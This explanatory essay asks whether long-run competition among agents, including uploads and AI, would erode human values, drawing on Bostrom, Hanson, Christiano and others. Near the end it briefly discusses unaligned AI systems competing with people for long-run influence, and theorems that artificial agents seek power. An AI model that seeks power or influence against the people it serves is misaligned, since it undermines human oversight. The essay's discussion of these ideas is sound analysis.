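# Would evolutionary selection erode human values in a long-run future of competing agents?

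## What does it mean for competition to erode values?

Value erosion is a lasting loss of influence, through competition, for the values people now hold. The political scientist Allan Dafoe coined the term. In a simple version of the worry, many independent agents (people, firms, states, perhaps machines) compete for resources over thousands or millions of years. Some care about things that don't help them grow, such as music or the welfare of strangers, while others put everything into expansion. If the expanders grow even slightly faster, their share of resources keeps rising, and eventually the other concerns guide almost nothing that happens, even though nobody argued against them or voted them down. Whether competition would work this way depends on how selection works, which biologists and economists had learned a good deal about before anyone applied it to the far future.

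### What selection requires

Selection is a change in the make-up of a population that happens because some types grow or spread faster than others and pass on their traits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* retells Darwin's example of wolves. Long-legged wolves catch more prey, so fewer of them starve and they leave more young. The young inherit the long legs and also do well, so the trait spreads through the population.

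In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Individuals must vary, the variants must differ in fitness, and fitness must be heritable, so that the offspring of fitter individuals tend to be fitter too. Fitness here means the rate at which a type increases its numbers or its share of resources in a given environment.

Selection does not require scarcity. Lewontin's example is two strains of bacteria in more nutrient broth than they can use, one of which divides faster. Suppose the strains start out equal in number, and one divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30. After ten hours the fast strain has doubled 30 times and the slow one 20 times, so the fast strain is larger by a factor of 2^10, or about a thousand. The slow strain is unharmed and has grown about a millionfold, but its share of the population has fallen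 from half to about 0.1%. The same arithmetic applies to wealth. If two types begin with holdings in the ratio R and grow at yearly rates g and h, their ratio after t years is R × ((1 + g)/(1 + h))^t. An agent that starts with 1% of all resources and grows at 3% a year while everyone else grows at 2% holds more than 99% after a thousand years.

Lewontin also left open how offspring come to resemble their parents. The resemblance can come from genes or upbringing, so selection can act on customs, firms and states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007), Darwin thought it acted on words, with shorter and easier forms displacing the rest. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* reports that about 10% of New Guinea's farming clans died out every 25 years. At that rate, only about an eighth of the clans existing at any one time would remain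 500 years later. The same work notes that when a group loses a war, its surviving members may quickly join the winners. Their old customs then disappear, so a value can die out even when the people who held it survive.

Copied software can also meet the conditions, since programs vary and users copy the ones that work best. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) models this for AI agents. It distinguishes three kinds of change: Darwinian selection on inherited behaviour; Lamarckian change, in which agents pass on improvements they acquired while operating; and change that the agents themselves direct.

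Lewontin himself came to doubt the extension to culture. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and Joseph Fracchia argued in 1999 that culture has no counterpart to biological reproduction or natural selection, and that evolutionary accounts leave out power and the particular history of each group. Defenders answer that a selective explanation of tools, for example, needs only variation, inherited resemblance over time, and some types spreading because they suit local demands better. An argument about value erosion probably needs no more than that. Culture still differs from biology in that people learn from peers, teachers and books as well as from parents, so a custom can spread quickly without its holders leaving more descendants than anyone else, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

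Selection also does not always end with one type taking over. If each of two types spreads only while it is the rarer one, the population settles into a stable mixture. The bacterial arithmetic assumes that the fast growers keep their advantage however common they become, and an argument for value erosion has to assume something similar.

### Motives and results

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian argued that firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their motives and whether or not reasoning produced the result. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be, although no traveller planned anything. If the petrol moves to another road, different travellers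 keep going.

Philosophers distinguish final values, which are things an agent wants for their own sake, from instrumental values, which are things it wants as a means to something else, such as money. Selection affects final values only through the behaviour they lead to. Suppose that two founders each reinvest every dollar for thirty years, one because she wants to endow a hospital and the other because he wants his family to own the largest firm in the country. Competition gives neither of them an edge during those years because they behave the same way, even though their final values differ.

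Values can change without selection through random drift, a change in the make-up of a population that comes from luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when their scores are level again. After ten years about a hundred pairs are still playing, and if the players leave the game to their heirs, a dozen or so pairs remain after a thousand years. Any tastes common among those last players did nothing to keep them in the game. Chance can also change values within a single line of descent, when an heir or a copy ends up with slightly different aims. Unintended change in the aims of an agent or its successors is called value drift, whatever its cause.

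Values can also change through deliberate reflection. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi imagines a socialist and a conservative who disagree largely because they have different beliefs about which policies work. Better social science might bring them together. He says moral views could converge too, either because there are moral facts to discover or because people who think through their values in the same way reach the same conclusions. If a civilisation gave up a value after this kind of reflection, that would not be value erosion, which covers only values lost to competitors.

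### A future that no one chose

Assadi, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls a future evolutionary when competition between actors moves the world in "a direction that almost no one would have chosen". "Almost no one" here means almost none of those who were dominant before the competition began. The definition excludes a compromise that leaves all of them half satisfied, because they could have reached it by bargaining. It also excludes competition that someone set up for a purpose, such as elections or a regulated market.

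Assadi uses "evolutionary future" as a descriptive term. Such a future might be good, and he leaves the question of how good or bad it would be to later work. Its inhabitants' approval does not settle whether it is evolutionary. In Hear This Idea's interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he expects that whoever lives in the future will probably find it reasonable, since many arrangements run better when the participants like them. His test is whether people would have chosen that future beforehand. The definition is slightly loose, because a world that nobody chose but everyone would have chosen does not count as evolutionary as he words it, yet he also says that his main interest is whether anyone had the power to choose.

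He describes two ways competition could lock in the future. If technology stops advancing, whatever practices are advantageous at that point may stay dominant indefinitely. Or competition may change what the actors want, so that a later generation able to choose its future will do so with altered values. He thinks that a world government, strong coordination among many parties or a strong advantage for defence over attack could each prevent this.

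Assadi's historical example is farming. Farming produces more food from a given area than foraging does, so farming societies could support larger populations and tended to win when they fought foragers over land. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves, and after some thousands of years nearly everyone on Earth was a farmer. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. The geographer Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody had made a decision. Stone Age people had no way to decide such a thing together.

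Other research fits the outline of Assadi's account. Farming villages arose independently in about a dozen regions, and rapid population growth often followed, according to *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*. *Spread of the cycles* cites an estimate that farming states had three times the population density of farming regions without states, and describes war as a "competitive ratchet" that favoured larger states over smaller ones. One people's unusual tastes can't easily explain why farming villages arose separately in so many places. But this doesn't show that competition was the cause, because all of them arose after the climate stabilised at the end of the last Ice Age, which alone may have made farming more attractive. Assadi claims only that his reading is plausible, and he concedes in the Hear This Idea interview that early farmers left no written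 accounts of what they would have preferred.

Farming is also an imperfect example of value erosion because it replaced a way of life, but less clearly replaced anyone's final values. Gowdy (2021), in *Hunter Gatherers and the Crisis of Civilization*, holds that the way people make a living shapes their values, and if he is right, farming probably changed those values deeply. But a forager who took up farming may have kept caring about the same children, friends and stories, and only had a harder time looking after them. The example is decent evidence that competition can produce large changes that no one chose, but much weaker evidence that it removes what people care about for its own sake.

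### Is the present an exception?

Assadi grants that competition does not seem to punish every idle pleasure for most people in rich countries today. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which he thinks harms their economies, yet they survive. Religions and constitutions have lasted for centuries without obviously being the most competitive ones available. He expects selection to return because two features of the present, wealth and rapid technical change, may be temporary.

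The argument about wealth goes back to Thomas Malthus. In the Malthusian condition, population growth pushes income down to subsistence, the level at which people can just replace themselves. This requires only a fixed supply of land or some other resource. While income is above subsistence, more children survive than it takes to replace their parents. More people then share the same land, and each has less, until births and deaths balance again. A better plough therefore raises incomes only until the population catches up, though the population stays larger. Over the past two centuries, incomes have risen above subsistence because output has grown faster than population.

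The economist Robin Hanson, in *This is the Dream Time* (2009), argues that the escape cannot last. If income doubled only once a century, it would multiply by about 10^3000 in a million years, but our galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. Better designs could draw more value from the same atoms, but according to an argument that Assadi attributes to the engineer Eric Drexler, under fixed laws of nature there is probably a best way to do most kinds of task, so improvement must slow as methods approach it.

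The other half of Hanson's case, that population will keep growing, is shakier. People in richer nations have had fewer children. Hanson answers that some groups, such as the Hutterites (a communal Christian sect), grow much faster than their neighbours and will in time outgrow the economy, unless strong central controls prevent it. Assadi told Hear This Idea that he is less sure, and pointed to a research note arguing that passing on a taste for large families is not enough to guarantee long-term growth. He gives some weight to another possibility, that if minds ever run on computers, they would be easy to copy and their population could explode without broad agreement that it should.

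Hanson calls the present a "dreamtime" because wealth lets people act on false beliefs and on values that don't help them survive or reproduce, and still live long, happy lives. Near subsistence, people who made the same choices would leave fewer descendants. He does not think the return to subsistence must be miserable, and expects our descendants to be "basically happy". But wealth gives only partial relief from selection, as Lewontin's bacteria show. A rich society protects people with unhelpful values, but a group that has twice as many children still takes population share from them.

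Rapid technical change also gives relief from selection, because a favoured practice needs time to spread through a whole population. If the conditions that favour it keep changing, it never finishes spreading. In terms of Alchian's example, the petrol stations keep moving, so no one set of travellers takes over the roads. Assadi expects that selection would have time to act on institutions once technology slowed or stopped. Looking back some fifteen years after his essay, Hanson wrote in *dreamtime drift* that he had seen how far cultural variety and selection pressures had fallen, but had given little thought to how hard and painful it might be to raise those pressures again.

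If the relief does end, one prediction is that competition will strip out whatever does not serve growth, perhaps even consciousness. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described such a scenario. The researcher Carl Shulman put forward a rival prediction in 2012, which Paul Christiano, also a researcher, developed in 2013. An agent with almost any long-term aim has reason to gather resources now and spend them on that aim later, when it is safe to do so. Selection would then favour patience, a readiness to weigh later outcomes nearly as heavily as earlier ones, but would not favour some of these aims over others. The two predictions differ on Lewontin's second condition, which here is whether agents that differ only in their final values would grow at different rates for long enough to matter.

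## How could evolution produce a future that no one wants?

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, described two ways in which competition could remove everything people value while technology and intelligence kept advancing. He was arguing against what he called the Panglossian view, which holds that evolution, whether biological, cultural or technological, will probably keep leading somewhere good. People who hold this view infer it from past progress, since life began without consciousness and later developed minds, language and reason, and the past few centuries have brought longer lives and far more wealth.

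The first of Bostrom's two objections is that the record may owe a lot to luck, and we would see the same record either way. Suppose that life arises on a million planets and dies out on 99.9% of them before anyone there can think about the past. Observers then exist on only a thousand planets, and all of them look back on an unbroken history of success. They would see the same kind of history if life nearly always succeeded. So we can't tell which is true from the bare fact that life on Earth produced intelligence, although we might be able to by studying more closely how it happened. This objection weakens the case for optimism but isn't a reason for pessimism.

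His other objection is that even a reliable trend can end. A child may grow taller every year until she is sixteen, and then stop. Bostrom sets aside sudden catastrophes, such as nuclear war, and futures in which life becomes simpler. He asks whether life could keep growing more complex and still lose everything that makes it worth having.

### Minds that outsource themselves

One of Bostrom's scenarios begins with uploading, a hypothetical technology that would scan a brain in fine detail and run a model of it on a computer. The resulting software, called an upload, would behave as the original person did. In the scenario, some uploads make many copies of themselves. Neuroscientists also learn to isolate modules, the parts of a mind that handle particular tasks, and to connect modules from different minds. A module that follows a common standard can work with more partners and so earns more,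 which pushes minds towards standard modules.

An upload could do its own arithmetic or rent a better arithmetic module whenever it does its accounts. Later it could hire a language module to put its thoughts into words, and then an executive module to read its goals and manage its money. Each purchase would make it more efficient. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves might enjoy it, but they would produce less than rivals that buy the services, and over time the rivals would take over. The economy may end up full of modules and colonies of modules, some of them much cleverer than any human but none of them conscious.

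Bostrom concedes that outsourcing might stop well short of this. A mathematics module might work properly only with a language module that fits it, and both might need a matching executive module. The most efficient bundle would then be about the size of a human mind. Firms face a similar choice. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because using the market has its own costs, such as finding suppliers and agreeing terms, so doing things in-house is often cheaper. Bostrom cites Coase but does not apply his theory to minds in detail. Bostrom replies that the human bundle may be the best one only for brains made of neurons, which can't copy a part at will or send large amounts of data straight into another brain.

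The scenario also assumes that a system built from rented modules would not be conscious, even if it did everything a person does. Bostrom compares it with corporations, which most people assume have no consciousness beyond that of their employees, and with single brain modules, which a surgeon can remove without wronging anyone. These comparisons don't settle whether such a system would be conscious, since there is no agreed theory of which arrangements of parts are conscious, but he needs only the possibility that it would not be. He sees no moral difference between a mind that runs on neurons and one that runs on silicon, so he is concerned about the loss of conscious beings, whatever they are made of.

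None of the uploads has to want this outcome. An upload hires an executive module to serve its own goals, and if the module works well, the upload's money still goes toward those goals. Selection acts against the uploads that value doing their own thinking and pay extra for it.

### Work without leisure

In Bostrom's other scenario, minds stay conscious but lose nearly everything they now enjoy. People value jokes, love, games, art, friendship and parenting for their own sake. These tastes evolved because they helped people's ancestors survive and reproduce, but they may not be an advantage in a different economy. The fittest way of life might be nonstop, repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

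Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents", from the Greek word for flourishing, for agents that keep consciousness and activities enjoyed for their own sake. Their rivals are fitness maximisers, which devote everything to their own growth and reproduction. A small difference in spending is enough to decide which group wins out. Suppose each group starts with half of all wealth and earns 4% a year on it. The fitness maximisers reinvest all their income, while the eudaemonic agents spend a tenth of theirs on music and holidays, so their wealth grows at 3.6%. After a thousand years the eudaemonic agents hold about 2% of all wealth. Bostrom counts the result as a disaster whether they eventually die out or live on with a dwindling share.

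### Why people do not already live this way

People still have few children and many hobbies, which may seem odd if enjoyable but unproductive tastes are such a handicap. Bostrom explains the small families by arguing that humanity is in evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that the dispositions people evolved no longer maximise their offspring in present conditions. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could. Few men do, because people mostly want sex and children to bring up. Before reliable contraception, those desires were enough to produce plenty of offspring.

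Small families could still be adaptive if their children did well enough to have more children themselves. In the *Introduction* and opening chapters of his 2016 book on uploads, Hanson reports some evidence that having fewer children did lead to more grandchildren early in the shift to smaller families. He says it clearly leads to fewer grandchildren today.

If technology and society stood still, Bostrom expects selection would close the gap. People might evolve a direct desire for descendants or an instinctive dislike of birth control. Culture might close it sooner. The Hutterites, for instance, oppose birth control, and their women have nine children on average. Bostrom cites a twin study of Western women in which Catholics had about 20% higher reproductive fitness than women of other religions. A 20% advantage per generation compounds to about sixfold over ten generations, but only if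 daughters keep their mothers' religion and the religion keeps its effect on family size. Ten generations is also about 250 years, and conditions could change again in that time.

### What fast copying would change

Uploads could reproduce much faster than humans. A human couple can produce about one child a year, and each child takes roughly fifteen years to reach sexual maturity. An upload could copy itself almost instantly, and the copy would already be a skilled adult. Bostrom thinks an upload population could double in days or less. At one doubling a day, a single upload would become more than eight billion after 33 days. If nothing stopped the doubling, there would be an upload for every atom in the galaxy in under eight months.

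The population could not grow exponentially forever, because every copy needs hardware and energy. Even if a civilisation spread in all directions at the speed of light, it would control a sphere whose radius grows in proportion to time, t. If matter is spread evenly, its resources grow as t^3. Their percentage growth rate, 3/t, keeps falling, from 3% a year after a century to 0.3% after a thousand years. A population growing at a constant 1% a year would therefore grow faster than its resources after 300 years. If it could keep growing at that rate for 3,000 years, resources per head would be about 500 million times smaller than at their peak.

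In practice, population growth would slow once most uploads could no longer afford to copy themselves, which is the Malthusian condition again. Bostrom argues that if uploads could copy themselves freely, a welfare programme that guaranteed each one a minimum income would soon go bankrupt, however fast the economy grew. Competition might also have effects before any competitors appear, because a state that expects its citizens' pleasant habits to make it fall behind may cut back on those habits in advance.

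All of this depends on unrestricted copying. A commenter on Hanson's *This is the Dream Time* objected that whoever is in charge will restrict reproduction wherever it causes them problems. Hanson answers in the book that uneven limits favour whoever is best at evading them, so only very strong worldwide control would work.

### Hanson's economics of uploads

Ten years before Bostrom's paper, Hanson (1994) explained in *If Uploads Come First* who would pay for the copies. His example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether more people like her exist. She agrees to be copied if the copy would find life worth living on what it could earn. The copy needs no savings, because it can borrow the price of its computer and repay the loan from its wages.

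Suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year and running an upload costs $10,000. One lawyer thinks life is worth living only above $60,000, so she stops copying herself when competition pushes the wage down to that level. Another, who would be content with $12,000, keeps making copies until the wage falls that far, and by then most contract lawyers are copies of her. Hanson points out that a few willing uploads are enough to lower wages this way, as long as there are too many of them to agree to keep wages up. If no upload knows a trade, lenders can finance copies to learn it.

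Wages can collapse in this way while total wealth rises. In a standard economic model, output is proportional to, for example, L^(2/3) × K^(1/3), where L is labour and K is capital. If the number of workers grows a thousandfold and the amount of capital stays the same, output and the income of capital owners both rise a hundredfold, while the wage falls to a tenth of what it was. The mechanism doesn't depend on brain scanning. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes the same argument about artificial workers, because people can't expand things like railways as fast as the computer hardware that would run such workers.

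Hanson thinks typical human values would change. He agrees that if they stayed fixed, they would halt the population explosion, since few people today would work for a subsistence wage. But the uploads that keep copying themselves as wages fall are those that value life even when it is hard, and their copies inherit that attitude far more reliably than children inherit their parents'. Investors would speed up this change by looking for the most capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, since those people are the most likely to repay their loans.

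Hanson expects selection among uploads to favour values that bring a lineage the highest long-term financial return, counting what it spends on skills and leisure as investments. Uploads that made copies just because they liked having them around would become numerous for a while and then lose out, because many of their copies would be poor investments. Leisure that makes an upload work better would survive, but "frills" that don't pay for themselves would disappear. Attitudes to death would also change, because an upload that is happy to make a copy for a risky venture, and thinks of the copy's likely end as no worse than forgetting a drunken party, would do better than one that is horrified by the idea. Bringing up children would nearly always be a bad investment when copies of trained adults are so cheap.

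This sounds much like Bostrom's second scenario, but Hanson recommends accepting it. Ordinary people who owned shares could stop working and get richer, and the uploads would have chosen many poorer copies over one richer self. He advises readers who don't want to become heavily copied uploads to get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage", which in effect means accepting value erosion in exchange for comfort.

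### How much would be left of a human life?

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, gives a much fuller picture of an economy run by uploads, which he calls ems. Most are copies of about a thousand exceptionally productive people. He expects almost all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of running an em once a thousand people have been scanned and engineers have found a thousand useful adjustments to their minds. Ems might work twelve hours a day as they experience it, but they need not feel hunger or pain. They still have friends and lovers, and they spend their leisure in beautiful virtual worlds. Hanson thinks they may become less inclined towards art, sex or parenting, but are unlikely to lose any major human capacity, because brains are too complex to redesign much.

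If Hanson is right about that, ems could not become Bostrom's mindless outsourcers, because nobody would know how to take a mind apart and rent out the pieces. But Hanson claims this only for the em era, which might last a year or two of calendar time, though fast ems would experience it as thousands of years. In 1994 he wrote that the upload era would end when people understood the brain well enough to split off partial minds. Bostrom's outsourcing starts at about that point, so both accounts could be true, one after the other.

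Ems also might not keep so much of human life. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), asked why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Hanson already expects workaholics, so the disagreement is about whether friendship and play make a worker more productive or just use up time. If Caplan is right, the em economy is close to Bostrom's world of ceaseless work. The margin above subsistence also matters, because it limits what an em can spend on pleasures that earn it nothing. Bayesian Investor noted in *The Age of Em* (2016) that Hanson hints at wages about 50% above subsistence, and that this is very different from 1%. A 50% margin would pay for some of these pleasures, but a 1% margin would pay for almost none.

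Hanson also states the assumptions behind his prediction of low wages, in a passage that Caplan quoted on Econlib. Enough ems must be willing to copy themselves for new jobs, and they must not have organised to avoid competing with one another. The first assumption seems easy to meet, since a few willing people are enough. The second is less certain, because an economy with only a thousand or so important families of copies would need far fewer parties to agree than an economy with as many separate workers as today's.

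### Would play and art survive as signals?

Evolutionary disequilibrium can explain small families but not dancing. Bostrom notes that people in the Pleistocene, whose habits suited their conditions much better than ours suit our own, also did many things with no obvious use. A common explanation is costly signalling, in which an animal or person shows off a hidden quality by doing something too demanding for anyone who lacks it. Only a healthy peacock can grow a huge tail, so peahens that prefer huge tails get healthy mates. A good joke may likewise advertise intelligence, and an expensive party may advertise wealth and allies. If future agents also needed to prove their qualities to one another, play and art might help them compete, and perhaps consciousness would too.

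Bostrom can't rule this out, but he gives three reasons to doubt it. One is that many of nature's showiest displays exist to attract mates, while uploads would reproduce by copying. This is probably the weakest of the three, because people also show off to friends, employers and rivals, and uploads would still have those.

His next reason is that future agents may have ways to prove their qualities that take fewer resources. Banks already prefer to check a customer's accounts than to judge her by her clothes. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly might certify its skill or honesty using a small fraction of the resources a display takes, and the certificate would still be hard to fake. Hanson's account of ems supports this, since he expects them to show off less than people do now, both because they are poorer and because they know each other better. An employer who has already hired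 ten thousand copies of someone would learn little more about her abilities from a display such as poetry. Auditing would replace displays less completely where nobody knows what to measure, as with the ability to come up with new ideas, though even there a long track record could provide much of the evidence.

The last reason is that a costly signal need not have any value in itself. At potlatch ceremonies in the American Northwest, Kwakiutl chiefs competed by publicly destroying large amounts of their own wealth. Destroying wealth can demonstrate it as well as a symphony can, and gang violence can demonstrate courage. Competition would keep whichever displays worked as signals, and it would be a coincidence if those were the ones we value. Signalling therefore gives some reason to expect that future agents will do things with no direct use, but much less reason to expect that they will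 make music.

### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom gives no probability for either scenario, and writes that we have "no strong reason either for or against" assuming that evolution leads to them by default. He is arguing against the Panglossian's confidence, so he needs only scenarios that nobody can dismiss. He also argues that if one of them is the default, only a singleton (a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level) could prevent it.

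He considers whether eudaemonic agents could protect themselves in an ordinary market by investing in whatever is most productive, including unconscious machines, and spending the returns on enjoyable lives later. He doubts that this would protect them forever, partly because stronger competitors might rob them and partly because their own values might change. But if neither happened, the eudaemonic agents who fell from half of all wealth to 2% could have kept their half by postponing the music and holidays.

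## Why might selection favour patience and resources over any particular values?

Shulman, and then Christiano, developed an argument that relies on postponement. In *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, Shulman (2012) imagined two civilisations that begin settling space at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they too can put nearly everything into expansion at first and create the happy lives later.

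Five months later, *Why might the future be good?* (Christiano, 2013) turned this into a general claim about selection. Christiano disagrees with people who expect competition to strip away empathy and leave only self-interest unless somebody makes an extraordinary effort to prevent it, because he thinks they are wrong about what selection rewards.

### The argument in steps

Christiano's argument breaks down into six steps:

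1. Any agent that cares about the future has reason to survive, gather resources and defend itself, whatever it finally wants.
2. A capable planner acts on those reasons, and puts off what it finally wants for as long as waiting will get it more.
3. Capable planners with different final values therefore behave alike while they compete.
4. Selection affects final values only through behaviour, so it doesn't favour one such planner's values over another's.
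5. Planners who care less about later outcomes start spending sooner, so they grow more slowly.
6. Selection therefore favours patience, but no particular values beyond that.

Suppose Christiano wants to fill the universe with happy people and a rival wants to fill it with copies of himself. If Christiano started making people happy straight away, the rival would expand unchecked and leave him little to work with. So Christiano gathers resources just as the rival does, or joins with others to stop the rival's expansion, and uses his share to create happy people once he has secured it. An observer watching them compete could not tell which was the altruist.

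The original post mostly contrasts altruists with egoists. In *Should we expect the future to be good?*, Crawford (2024) replaces the altruists with "longtermists", meaning those who care most strongly about the future, because he finds the argument much less plausible otherwise. The change matters because the rival who wants copies of himself is completely selfish but cares intensely about the distant future, so if the argument is right, he will do well.

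Others have claimed something like the argument's first step for agents in general, and some have tried to prove it. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, David Thorstad describes five problems with the leading theorems that artificial agents are likely to seek power. Christiano's argument requires a weaker claim, since it concerns only agents that already care about the long-run future. But even some of these agents can use only limited resources. A woman who wants her village church to stand for ten thousand years needs money for repairs and perhaps some guards, but more resources beyond that would do very little for her. She would probably stop expanding long before someone who wants as many churches as possible. The argument works best for agents who can always use more resources to further their aims.

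An agent's discount factor measures its patience. It is the number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies the value of an outcome for each year of delay. Suppose that investments return 5% a year and an agent values each extra dollar spent on its aim equally. Waiting a year turns $1.00 into $1.05. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.97, that is worth 0.97 × 1.05, or about $1.02 today, so it waits. An agent with a factor of 0.93 values it at about $0.98 and spends now. If returns later fall to 2%, the agent with 0.97 starts spending too, while one with 0.99 keeps investing. So agents that invested equally well when returns were high can behave differently when returns fall, and the more patient ones then accumulate more resources.

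Christiano gives examples from finance, population and politics. Patient investors earn more over time and end up with much of the wealth, a claim that economists have studied formally. People who care about the future may have more children as a way to influence it. And people who care what government looks like in a hundred years will use their political influence to shape it rather than to win today. He concludes that, if selection works efficiently, the most influential people in a thousand years will be those who today care what happens in a thousand years, and that preferences about what happens to oneself, at least if "oneself" is defined narrowly, will eventually disappear.

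Finance is the strongest of these examples, because people can save money and earn a return on it. A politician who doesn't run this year can't save the votes for a later election. Having children helps only if they grow up to share their parents' concern, and Christiano himself thinks people are bad at passing on their values.

### What happens to each group's share

Biologists and game theorists describe this kind of competition with the replicator equation. According to *Replicator Dynamics*, Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker first formulated it in 1978, and Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund gave it its name in 1983. Let x_i be the share of the population, or of its resources, that belongs to type i, and let f_i be that type's growth rate. Then

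dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f̄), where f̄ = x_1 f_1 + x_2 f_2 + … + x_n f_n.

The term f̄ is the average growth rate, weighted by each type's share. A type's share rises when the type grows faster than this average and falls when it grows more slowly.

If final values make no difference to growth, every type has the same rate f. The shares add up to 1, so the average is also f, the bracket is zero, and no share ever changes. This holds even if f changes over time. All the types might grow together for a century and then shrink together in a famine, and each would still have its original share.

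Patience affects how fast wealth grows. Suppose everyone earns 5% a year on their wealth. Patient people reinvest all of this income, so their wealth grows at 5% a year, while impatient people spend two fifths of it, so their wealth grows at 3%. Both groups include some people who want to preserve forests and others who want to build cathedrals. Those who want to preserve forests start with half of all wealth, but few of them are patient.

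| Group | Growth rate | Share at the start | Share after 300 years | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, wants forests | 5% | 1% | 19.1% | 20% |
| Patient, wants cathedrals | 5% | 4% | 76.4% | 80% |
| Impatient, wants forests | 3% | 49% | 2.3% | almost 0% |
| Impatient, wants cathedrals | 3% | 46% | 2.2% | almost 0% |

Patient people go from 5% of all wealth to more than 95% in three centuries. Among them, cathedral builders always hold four times as much as forest lovers, as the argument predicts. But the share of wealth held by all forest lovers, patient or not, falls from a half to a fifth. This happens because fewer of them were patient to begin with, not because they love forests.

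So selection for patience can still greatly reduce the influence of a value whose supporters are mostly impatient, but if the argument is right, the decline eventually stops. The forest lovers' share settles at a fifth, the same share of patient people's wealth that forest lovers held at the start. It therefore matters what today's most patient people want, which the equation doesn't determine.

The result changes if some aims do bring faster growth. Crawford considers a population in which 1% are longtermists whose values Christiano would roughly share. They grow at a rate of 1.5 per period while everyone else grows at 1, and after ten periods they make up 60% of the population. Crawford then adds a small group of fanatics, people who care just as much about the future but whose values Christiano would reject, such as Nazis. They start at 0.2% and grow at 1.8. The original longtermists'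 share now rises to just over 20% and then declines. They still grow at 1.5, but the spread of the fanatics has raised the average growth rate above that.

Crawford concedes that one fanatical group is rather implausible as the permanent holder of such an advantage, but he finds it equally implausible that Christiano's allies would always outgrow every fanatical group. Christiano's argument gives a reason to expect neither, because two groups that plan well and care equally about the future should grow at the same rate. The model doesn't show which of them is right, since its growth rates are assumptions. It does show that a value isn't safe just because the people who hold it outgrow impatient people.

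Cressman and Tao (2014), in *The replicator equation and other game dynamics*, note that the equation was originally developed for symmetric games, in which all players have the same strategies available. In those games, a strategy's growth rate can depend on which strategies everyone else is using. The basic equation also leaves out mutation. Unlike in human families, every forest lover's heir is a forest lover, and no new type ever appears.

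If capable planners behave alike while they compete, a world full of patient altruists would look much like a world full of Bostrom's fitness maximisers during that time. Both groups would work, save and expand, and spend little on things like concerts. After the competition ended, the altruists would begin to spend on what they care about, while the fitness maximisers would still want only more growth. If it never became safe to spend, the altruists would have kept their influence without ever using it for what they value.

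### Why history looks different

Christiano admits that the past doesn't seem to fit his argument. Evolution has filled the world with animals that eat, fight and breed, and it has not obviously favoured all values equally. He thinks this is partly because animals don't usually plan backwards from a distant outcome. A salmon swims upstream without working out that this will leave more salmon. An animal with some other long-term goal would never plan to survive and breed as a means to that goal, so evolution could favour only drives that led directly to survival and breeding.

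He sees something similar in human organisations. Those that value expansion for its own sake expand aggressively, while others find it hard to expand for another purpose without compromising their values. A restaurant chain whose owners want more restaurants can just open them. But a monastery that opened restaurants to pay for centuries of prayer would need managers who cared about restaurants, and after a few decades its business might be thriving while its monks rarely prayed.

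His other explanation is that people copy their values badly. Someone who wants to influence the distant future needs successors who share her aims, but children grow up with aims of their own. Founding an institution doesn't solve the problem, because it has to hire staff, and Christiano expects its values to drift slowly back towards those of the people it can recruit. In Lewontin's terms, the values of human planners don't meet the condition of heritability. Even the habit of planning for the long term is hard to pass on, so selection has had little chance to make it more common.

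If this is right, history doesn't refute Christiano's argument, but it doesn't support it much either. The argument is about agents that plan over very long periods and leave faithful successors, and no such agents have existed long enough for us to see the result.

Christiano thinks machine intelligence could remove the problem of copying values from one generation to the next, and that this may be the most fundamental change it would bring to evolution. If each generation could directly control the values of the next, selection could act on those values directly. That would help a patient altruist, whose successors would remain altruists. But it would also let selection work against any value that slowed its holders down even slightly, because their successors would inherit the same handicap. Better copying therefore makes it more important that planners with different values behave alike.

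In the comments on the post, a reader asked why people would manage to build reliable long-term planners before competition changed their values. Christiano agreed that he had not addressed this. He had argued that values about the long term will dominate in the long term, but in the short term, particularly during a transition to machine intelligence, human values could change in important ways. He thought people would more likely than not handle the transition, mainly because everyone wants the same outcome.

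### Copying a rival's strategy

Six years later, in the post *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) stated a more general idea about unaligned AI, meaning AI systems whose aims conflict with what people want. The assumption is that for any strategy such a system could use to shape the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an analogous strategy that would bring it a similar amount of "flexible influence".

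Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to use it for. Money is fairly flexible, since it can pay for a hospital or an army, but a finished cathedral is much less so. Christiano insists on flexibility because people don't yet know what they want in the long run, whereas an AI with a simple aim may know exactly. If the assumption holds, people can compete first and take their time working out what they value. This extends the 2013 argument, which concerned agents that already had long-term aims.

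The phrase "strategy stealing" comes from the mathematics of games. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark on the board never hurts its owner. Suppose the second player had a guaranteed winning strategy. The first player could mark any square, then follow that strategy as if the opening mark weren't there. If the strategy later required the square they had already marked, they could mark any other empty square instead. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

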